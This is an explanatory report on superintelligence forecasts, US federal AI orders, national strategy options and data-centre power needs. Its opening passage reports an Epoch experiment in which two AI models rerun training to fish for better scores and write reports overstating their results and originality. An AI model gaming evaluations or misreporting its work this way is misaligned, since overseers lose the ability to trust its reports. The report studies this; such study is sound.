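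Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier techniques. After Epoch corrected for training time and excluded improvements that did not count, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also wrote reports that made their results look better and more original than they were.

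Epoch then tried newer models, whose training data probably included the paper on the human method. They still did not match the human method's results, which suggests that carrying out an idea, and not only coming up with one, is hard for them. The experiment covers only one invention, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

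Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models eleven tasks from its normal work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the results Epoch published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent, but none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

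These results are compatible with METR's. An engineer who works much faster with AI can help a company double its pace, even if the AI couldn't do the research alone. But the forecast of an automated researcher depends on AI being able to work alone. In the scenarios behind the February 2027 date, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Epoch's results are hard to reconcile with that, unless the models companies keep for internal use are much better than the ones Epoch tested. The dates in late 2027 and 2028 assume less and are easier to defend.

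### Who gains from which claim

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

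A figure just under two kept Anthropic below its own threshold. By early November, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Investors who believe that Claude is transforming research may pay more for the shares. But in September Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to impress investors. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales, although it could protect the company's lead.

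The AI Futures Project also wants AI development to slow down. Its *AI 2040* sets out a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a near date makes such a plan more urgent. But in August the group reported almost no change in its forecast, although a more alarming one would have served its cause just as well.

Companies that want public help to build data centres also benefit from the belief that superintelligence is near. But if superintelligence will arrive before the data centres get electricity, its nearness is no longer a reason to build them quickly.

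### A grid connection that arrives in 2033

If a company applies in December 2026 to connect a new data centre to the grid and waits seven years, it gets its electricity in December 2033. That is six years after the end of 2027 and more than five years after mid-2028, the latest date that Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations give for the automated researcher.

Only drastic reform would change this. If the government halved the wait, the data centre would not get power until mid-2030. To have it by mid-2028, the wait would have to fall to 18 months.

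The connection might still be valuable, because a country would need chips, and electricity for them, to run its AI in 2033. But this argument supports using superintelligence widely after someone has built it, not the claim that the country needs the connection to build it first. If superintelligence takes until 2040, the power will be available seven years early, and other customers could use it in the meantime if the location suits them.

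If superintelligence is one or two years away, the data centres that matter are those already running or almost finished. A government cannot add much to them by then, but it can influence who uses them, how the companies test their models and how well they protect those models from theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. In that case, one successful theft would greatly reduce any lead gained from years of subsidies for American chips and power.

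A near date alone doesn't settle whether a government should speed up or slow down. It could justify a rush to build, but it leads Lifland and colleagues to call for a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to make an automated researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. The choice also depends on how much people think a country would gain by arriving first. RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the government on defence, describes an exercise in *Infinite Potential* in which participants played out a contest between the United States and China to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, but their willingness to take steps that might destabilise relations with China depended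 on how large and lasting they thought the first country's advantage would be.

### Which measures depend on the date

Many of the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic make sense on any timeline. Incident reporting and independent tests are useful for today's models, which people can already misuse. Better statistics on jobs cost little, and unemployment benefits that expand automatically cost almost nothing extra until unemployment rises. New transmission lines serve homes and factories as well as data centres. The case for making advanced chips outside Taiwan depends on the risk of an invasion, so it would hold even if AI stopped improving.

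RAND makes a similar argument for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents and attacks. It suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the competition that follows. Resilience would matter more if accidents were severe and spread from one system to another.

Some measures are justified only if superintelligence is near. An immediate pause in frontier development is the clearest example. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, a pause now would delay useful products, and safety researchers would learn little from it that they could not learn later from better models. Emergency powers to take over private data centres are also justified only if superintelligence is near, as is paying almost any price for electricity available within 18 months. So is lasting income support for most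 of the population, because AI has so far had no large effect on employment.

Measures that rely on people and take years to work make sense only if superintelligence does not arrive first. A new doctoral programme produces its first graduates after about five years, and TSMC needed decades to lead the world in chipmaking. Retraining workers for a new career is a good investment if that career will still exist when they finish. The same applies to the early measures from Anthropic that tie income to having a job.

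RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends preparing for a long contest with China to spread AI through the economy. It argues that American security officials are wrong to see the competition as a sprint to AGI. This strategy is strong if the technology develops gradually, because countries gain from AI only when firms and agencies use it. But if one company automated its own research in 2027, the strategy would leave the government poorly prepared for the next year. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the same trade-off for the sceptics, who avoid overbuilding by spending less but have few hedges if China's AI pulls ahead of America's.

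### Keeping options open

A common reply is that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so governments should choose policies that let them change course. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, stresses that superintelligence "is not a given" and that a strategy has to allow for uncertainty about who will hold power over AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, examines how AGI would affect the rivalry with China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive.

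The grid connection shows how an option works. Suppose a power line costs $1 billion and takes seven years to complete, including $50 million and three years for surveys, permits and land. A government that pays for this preparation now can decide in 2029 whether to build the line. If demand for AI has collapsed by then, it loses $50 million instead of $1 billion. If demand is strong, the line is ready in 2033. A government that waits until 2029 to start gets the line in 2036.

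RAND applies this thinking to superintelligence as a whole in a 2026 paper on how the United States can "secure geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence". It recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The strategy aims to preserve America's ability to secure an advantage while making sure that humanity survives and keeps control over its own future. It has four parts:

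- **A healthier relationship between people and AI.** The government would fund safety research, prepare society for disruption and spread the benefits.
- **Security and oversight.** It would develop ways to find out what the most advanced systems at home and abroad can do, track the compute behind them and verify possible international agreements.
- **Reform of existing security institutions.** Defence and intelligence agencies would prepare for the changes AI brings and learn to use it.
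- **The capacity to respond.** Officials, companies and citizens would get better information, and the government would write emergency plans for crises.

The RAND paper identifies five uncertainties that should determine which strategy is best: how close AI is to the point where its dangers outweigh its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether a government can suppress AI projects at home or abroad. It then describes seven archetypal strategies, each of which depends on particular answers to some of these questions.

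| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China, sharing compute and control | Rivals can cooperate and check on each other |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, gradual releases and incident reports | People and AI can coexist, and society can recover from accidents |
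| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | Countries can agree to hold back |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign projects, by force if necessary | A government can find and suppress such projects |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that can withstand AI threats | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible |
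| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid improvement to make AI safe | Danger is distant, or holding AI back is more dangerous |

Only the first of the five uncertainties is directly about timing. Even if everyone knew when superintelligence would arrive, the United States would still have to choose between racing China and making an agreement with it, and that choice depends mostly on whether China would honor the agreement.

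In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) used six archetypal strategies from an earlier RAND paper to look for "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking under any comprehensive strategy. They expected AI to become a major source of national power, though possibly later than enthusiasts claim.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), narrows the aim to avoiding disaster. It compares the present with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, which developments in strategy helped to stabilise. They think a race is dangerous because each side expects the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims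 to leave the United States in a tolerable position even if somebody else reaches AGI first, not to win the race or slow it. The prospect of a tolerable outcome would also make a desperate attack less tempting.

### The cost of hedging

Clark concludes from RAND's paper that the United States would have to spend a lot of money just to keep its options open, though he gives no figure. He thinks current policy is close to pure acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

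How much a government should spend depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon. If it has a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028, a measure that helps only in that case is worthwhile when its benefit would be at least about three times its cost. At 5 percent, the benefit would have to be at least twenty times the cost. Even a sceptic should therefore support a few cheap precautions against a catastrophe, but the case for expensive ones, such as a pause, depends on believing the forecast.

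An option also has to be ready in time. Paying for the early stages of a power line is a good hedge if superintelligence arrives in 2035, but useless if it arrives in 2028. A government that takes both dates seriously has to pay for two sets of precautions and will probably waste one of them.

Some options also undermine each other. The United States has to build quickly and deny chips to China to keep dominance possible, but it also has to persuade China that it is not seeking dominance if it wants to keep a joint halt possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance because either country might act rashly if it thought the other was about to succeed. Freedom of Action can put off the choice between dominance and a joint halt for a while, but each year of racing makes an agreement harder to reach.

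Waiting is useful only if a government learns something before it has to decide. CFR points out that the frontier laboratories now hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do. The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is in the passages that Anthropic redacted. Giving a few security-cleared officials regular access to that evidence would cost far less than a power plant, and it could begin within months, soon enough to matter even if the shortest forecasts are right.

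## What is the US government doing in the name of superintelligence?

Most of the federal AI programme would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived. Since returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump has put government laboratories to work on AI for science, offered finance for AI exports, exchanged chip subsidies for shares in Intel and told agencies to remove rules that slow AI companies. The order with superintelligence in its title, from September 2026, changes the term the government uses for AI and provides no money.

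### What an executive order can do

Nearly all of this is based on executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order can set deadlines and direct money that Congress has already approved, but it cannot raise taxes, approve new spending or make companies apply for a licence that no law requires. This is why so many of Trump's AI measures are voluntary or depend on existing budgets. A later president can also cancel an order without going through Congress.

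| Measure | Legal tool | Money | Early results and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommendations to agencies | None of its own | Three executive orders on the day of release |
| AI exports programme, July 2025 | Executive order | Existing federal loans, guarantees and insurance | Programme launched in October 2025 with a request for comments |
| Intel stake, August 2025 | Share purchase, using grants already awarded | $8.9 billion | An agreed stake of 9.9 percent |
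| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Executive order | Existing Energy Department budgets, including $320 million announced in December 2025 | Agreements with 24 organisations by the end of 2025 |
| Challenge to state AI laws, December 2025 | Executive order | None; puts some broadband grants to states at risk | A Justice Department task force |
| Early access to frontier models, June 2026 | Executive order | Existing budgets | Voluntary framework due by 1 August 2026 |
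| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Executive order | None | New wording on government websites; draft legal definition due 28 November 2026 |

### The Action Plan and its offshoots

Three days after taking office, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The plan came out in July with more than 90 recommendations. Many concern construction, including quicker permits for data centres and chip factories, a stronger power grid, and more trained electricians. Others are close to what safety researchers ask for, such as having CAISI test frontier models for national security risks and having the government fund research on how to understand and control AI systems. These recommendations become policy only if agencies act on them and find the money.

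Trump signed three orders on the day the plan appeared. One dealt with permits for data centres, and another set up the exports programme. The third stopped the government from using models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas".

*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) aims to have American AI technologies and standards "adopted worldwide". Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support. If a foreign ministry wants to buy a selected package but cannot borrow cheaply, the Export-Import Bank can lend it the money or guarantee a private loan. Another federal agency can insure the investors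 against political upheaval.

Selling American chips and software abroad is a reasonable commercial strategy, because customers who build on them would find it costly to switch to Chinese ones later. But it has little to do with building superintelligence first, and could even hinder it, because a chip in a foreign data centre is not available to an American laboratory.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order, created a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put some federal broadband grants at risk for states whose laws the administration considers too onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states.

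### The Genesis Mission

Trump's November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission directs the Department of Energy to build a research platform. The department, which runs 17 national laboratories, is to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and automated equipment so that AI models can propose experiments and help carry them out. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the United States as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Trump compared the mission with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

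Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the department had 120 days to catalogue datasets suitable for AI research and provide a way to track where the data came from. It also had to identify computers for the work, including cloud systems for training AI. The order required a first working demonstration on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

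Genesis has far less dedicated funding than the Manhattan Project, to which it has been compared. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion today. The Energy Department announced $320 million for Genesis in December 2025, about 1 percent of that amount, although the laboratories' ordinary budgets also contribute. Genesis also has different aims. It applies AI to materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy, and AI companies supply many of the models. It could produce valuable science with systems far short of superintelligence.

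### Shares in Intel and other suppliers

Intel is the only American company that both designs advanced processors and makes them in its own factories, and in 2025 it was losing money. Under the CHIPS Act, the government had promised Intel grants that it would pay as the company reached construction and production milestones. Intel had received $2.2 billion of that money.

In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms. It agreed to give Intel the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, in return for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, so the government bought at a discount of about 17 percent. Existing shareholders paid for the discount, because the new shares reduced their stake in the company.

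Taxpayers did better from this than they would have from a grant, at least at first. Intel's shares ended 2025 at around $37, which valued the full holding at about $16 billion. But Intel no longer had to meet most of the milestones attached to its grants, and the government gave up its right to reclaim money or share in profits from the $2.2 billion it had already paid. The government also took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It therefore has a financial interest in Intel's success but less power than before to make the company build factories.

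One clause of the government's deal with Intel directly serves national capacity by making it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories. If Intel's share of its own factory business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share.

The government has also made smaller deals further down the supply chain. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output for ten years. The guarantee offers protection against Chinese producers, who can drive a new mine out of business by selling cheaply for a few years. In December the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the machines that print advanced chips. None of these deals gave the public a share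 in a company that trains frontier models.

### Early access to frontier models

The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closest to dealing with the most capable systems. Its subject is computer security. Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

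A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as banks, power utilities and other companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners would then have some time to find and repair weak points before the public got the model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days.

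Trump also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the first security tasks as due on 2 July. The White House budget office was to look for existing grant programmes that could help fund the work, and the whole order is subject to congressional appropriations.

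Taking part is voluntary. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a company can decline to share a model, or share it and still release it after the government has found something alarming. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, one of the four risks on Amodei's list. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses, or at automating AI research, would not become a covered model. Even so, a month's warning is useful, and rural hospitals and small banks, which the order names as possible users of these tools, could not pay for such help themselves.

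### What the September order changes

Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. A week earlier he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his followers on Truth Social choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

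The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the term for Congress to consider. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order gives agencies no money or new powers and doesn't require companies to do anything.

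Until Congress acts, the federal term "super intelligence" (SI) covers exactly what the law already calls artificial intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes spam filters, so the federal term has almost nothing in common with superintelligence in the usual sense, and we can't tell from an agency's spending on "SI" whether the agency expects such a system.

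The wording has changed unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page tracking the order, records 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov on 2 October. By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises companies to prepare for two vocabularies, because state laws and companies' own contracts still refer to AI.

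A new legal definition could have larger effects. Wiley's lawyers expect it to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal AI research and standards. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout those laws with a term limited to systems that surpass human experts, programmes that now support any kind of AI would cover far fewer projects. A broad definition would change only the wording. Critics suspect the new name has a political purpose, and Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) treats it as an intervention in the debate over where AI will lead.

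The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) lists their commitments: internal controls on frontier models, outside assessment of those controls, and board oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal enforcement mechanism. If the companies keep to it, it covers more than the June order because it includes biosecurity and how companies manage their models before release.

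Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* describes it as a four-member team led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members come from intelligence, competition policy, military research and federal personnel management. By the evening of 5 October, Inside the Suits had checked the White House site and found no order or memorandum establishing the Force. Without one, the Force has no defined powers or budget.

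### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government go much further and set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top-priority rating for the goods they need. The Pentagon normally reserves that rating for its most urgent weapons programmes. Under it, a transformer manufacturer, for example, would have to supply the AI project before its other customers. This could shorten the project's wait for equipment without any subsidy, but customers who had ordered earlier would wait longer.

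In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security, examined what such a project would need. Their main worry was security. After interviewing people from intelligence, special operations and the AI laboratories, they concluded that China could probably steal the leading companies' models. They also warned that a cheap attack on the right equipment could put a very expensive data centre out of action for months, and that many replacement parts come from China. Inside the project, they saw a danger that its makers could not contain the system, or that a small group of officials or executives could gain control of it and answer to nobody.

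A project that ignored these problems would mostly pay for research that China could copy. But fixing them with guards, vetted staff, trusted suppliers and isolated networks slows construction and research, and the reason for having a national project is speed. Protection is also hard to add to a finished building, so the decision has to come early.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect sabotage, but they draw a different conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare a bid for superintelligence to an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and they would deter both sides by accepting that each can wreck the other's most dangerous projects. They would still have the United States compete where a gain does not threaten the other side's survival, by adopting AI in its military, ending the military's dependence on Chinese drone parts, building advanced chip factories at home and easing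 immigration for AI researchers. They would also write laws requiring AI agents to be loyal to the customers they act for and to take reasonable care not to harm others.

These steps help a country whether it wins a race or avoids one. Current federal policy fits this part of their plan better than a Manhattan Project. The government has bought stakes in a chipmaker and a mine, while private companies develop the frontier models with their own money. Immigration policy is the exception, because in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers.

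### The argument for racing

Even a cautious government could see a case for moving fast, given the possibility that AI will soon do most AI research. If that happens, a lead of a few months could grow, because the leading country would have better AI working on the next system. Other countries might never catch up. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of this cannot treat AI as an ordinary industry.

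On this view, China will not stop if the United States does. China is adding electricity generating capacity, the input that takes longest to build, much faster than the United States. American firms and their allies still lead in chips, but China is spending heavily to catch up. Support for American AI is therefore worth more now than it will be in five years.

A lead also gives American companies time to be careful. If they are twelve months ahead, they can spend six of those months testing a dangerous system and still be ahead. If the two countries are level, any delay gives the lead to a government that Americans trust less. So people who care about safety also have a reason to want the United States in front. Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position".

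The point about caution is the strongest part of this argument, but it is the part federal policy does the least about. The orders don't require companies to use a lead to work on safety, and American companies compete with each other as well as with China. A laboratory that is twelve months ahead of its Chinese rivals but three weeks ahead of its nearest American one can pause for only three weeks before it loses its lead. The government would need some power to make all the American companies wait in order to turn a national lead into time for testing, and the June order avoids creating that power.

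### Who carries the risk?

*The Big AI State* (January 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, argues that the state is taking on risk that private companies should bear. Under the exports programme, for example, if a foreign buyer defaults on a federal loan, taxpayers bear the loss because the American supplier has already been paid. Intel also received public money before its factories met their targets. Once a government has called an industry essential to national security and owns shares in it, investors may expect a rescue and so lend more freely.

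Supporters reply that shares, unlike grants, let the public profit from success. They can also point to David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

That works if one company fails through its own mistakes, but not if demand for AI is lower than everyone expected. All five would then be in trouble together, along with their lenders and the utilities that had built power plants for them, and the promise would be hardest to keep.

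The government's direct sums are so far small by the industry's standards: $8.9 billion for Intel and $320 million for Genesis. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made around $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres. The objection is therefore weak as a description of who has paid for the build-out until now, but much stronger as a warning about guarantees, which do not show up as spending until someone defaults.

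### Does the race create the danger?

Advocates of slowing down disagree that the main danger is losing the race. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first will be the first to have an accident. Racing makes that accident more likely, because the easiest way to save time is to test less. It also encourages more racing, since each government uses the other's speed to justify its own.

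In September 2026, some AI company leaders began to favor slowing down. Amodei asked the whole industry to do so in the same month that he signed the White House accord. According to Talking Points Memo, the signing ceremony came soon after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

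The usual objection is that a slowdown in one country only changes who reaches superintelligence first. This applies to the lawsuit, because if the plaintiffs win, a Californian court will bind five American defendants and no Chinese company. It applies less to Amodei's appeal, but any firm can ignore an appeal and gain customers by doing so. Most serious proposals for a slowdown therefore depend on an agreement with China and a way to check compliance, perhaps by monitoring large data centres.

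The main question is whether China would accept such an agreement, and American policy makes it harder to answer. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. There may be good reasons to distrust such bodies. But the claim that China would never agree to a limit is a weak argument for racing as long as the United States opposes the institutions that would negotiate and verify one.

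The argument for slowing down applies fully only to measures that speed up frontier training or AI research itself, although both sides tend to treat all acceleration as the same. In the federal programme, it applies mainly to the effort to remove state safety laws and the lack of any power to delay a release. It hardly applies to support for Intel or rare earths, because a chip factory that opens in 2030 does little to shorten safety tests in 2027, and rare earths have many other uses.

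### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They cannot repeal Trump's orders on their own, because he can veto a bill and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. The quickest thing they can do is investigate. Committee chairs can demand the terms of the Intel deal, ask which models the NSA has classed as covered, and question the companies about what they have done under the accord.

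Congress has more leverage over funding, because Genesis and the June order both depend on annual appropriations that it can cut, increase or attach conditions to. It could, for example, fund CAISI to test models for biological risks as well as cyberattacks, or forbid new share purchases unless the company accepts production targets. Trump would still have to sign the spending bill, but he needs one each year to keep the government running.

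A law on frontier models would take longer, but Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026. The first title of their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* deals with the governance of frontier AI. Someone would have to introduce the bill afresh in the new Congress. A bargain is possible, because the companies badly want a single national standard and many Democrats oppose overriding state AI laws without strong federal rules in exchange. Congress could also make testing compulsory, which the June order avoids.

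Kratsios's definition of "Super Intelligence" depends on the same Congress. If Democrats ignore it, the term will still have the meaning that a 2020 law gives to artificial intelligence, which covers even spam filters.

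## How much electricity and compute would be needed, and who pays?

A one-gigawatt data centre holds nearly half a million of the AI chips that companies are installing in 2026, and a year's wait for electricity costs its owner roughly $5.5 billion. The companies building such sites can mostly pay for them, but they lack a quick way to get power, and governments control much of how quickly they can get it. The main financial risk to the public is having to pay for power plants and power lines that AI companies request but don't end up using.

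### How much power AI uses

A gigawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures how much it uses over time. A one-gigawatt site running at full power for a year uses about 8.8 TWh.

The International Energy Agency publishes some of the most widely used forecasts. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50 percent in 2025 and should triple by 2030. In November the agency put the 2030 total at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

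Other estimates differ, even for past years. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports 447 TWh for 2025 and 565 TWh for 2026. Epoch AI expects AI data centres alone to draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA's 950 TWh for all data centres equals an average of 108 gigawatts, so the two forecasts are consistent only if Epoch means peak demand or if AI uses nearly all of the total.

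Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. Wilden's *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts expect data centre demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030. The government's near-term forecast is much more modest. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total US consumption to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026, equivalent to only about 11 gigawatts of constant demand, and by 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Some of the difference arises because developers want to build more than they will manage to switch on.

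Nobody knows how much electricity and compute superintelligence would need. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. By early 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single 5-gigawatt machine for as soon as 2028. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, though newer uses, such as video and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Forecasts of electricity and compute needs therefore reflect what companies hope to sell, and a government that builds to meet them is planning for commercial demand.

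### From an empty site to a working data centre

Developers usually start by looking for land with electricity nearby, since companies can train models almost anywhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes developers in Oregon who wanted to convert a closed tile factory and learned that the power company would first have to study its lines extensively. They decided to build their own power supply.

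The developer then needs permits for construction and, if the site will have its own gas turbines, for air pollution. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, received its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana went through air-quality permitting during construction and had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months.

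The grid connection usually takes longest. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants could carry the extra load at the busiest times. If not, it has to add equipment. In North America, a large transformer takes more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five. A new transmission line takes about ten years. Developers lengthen the queue by applying in several places for a project they will build only once, if at all. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data centre requests are withdrawn when utilities ask for money.

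New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. In 2024, American projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, and typically needed another 35 months to start operating. Texas connects new plants in two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country. Texas lets a plant start before all the line upgrades are complete and reduces its output when the lines are full.

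The chips arrive near the end, because they and the other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the cost and lose value while they sit idle. The chips have also become harder to get. The IEA expects the fast memory they require to remain in short supply at least through the end of 2027.

Developers have to secure some of the money for a site years before it earns anything. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 2026 spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. The companies can no longer cover this from their own funds alone, so the pace of construction now depends partly on how confident lenders and investors are in AI.

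Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American site takes 18 months from announcement to first operation if it has its own power, and 30 months if it waits for the grid. These estimates rest partly on their judgment. They started with averages of 13 and 25 months from Epoch AI's data on real projects, then added five months to each because queues are growing and the sample may favour fast projects. A seven-year wait would therefore be slow, but a typical project announced in December 2026 would still not run on grid power until mid-2029.

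### What a year's delay costs

The Carnegie paper contains a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. It works like this:

1. Each chip earns $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time. Its price falls as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces it after four years.
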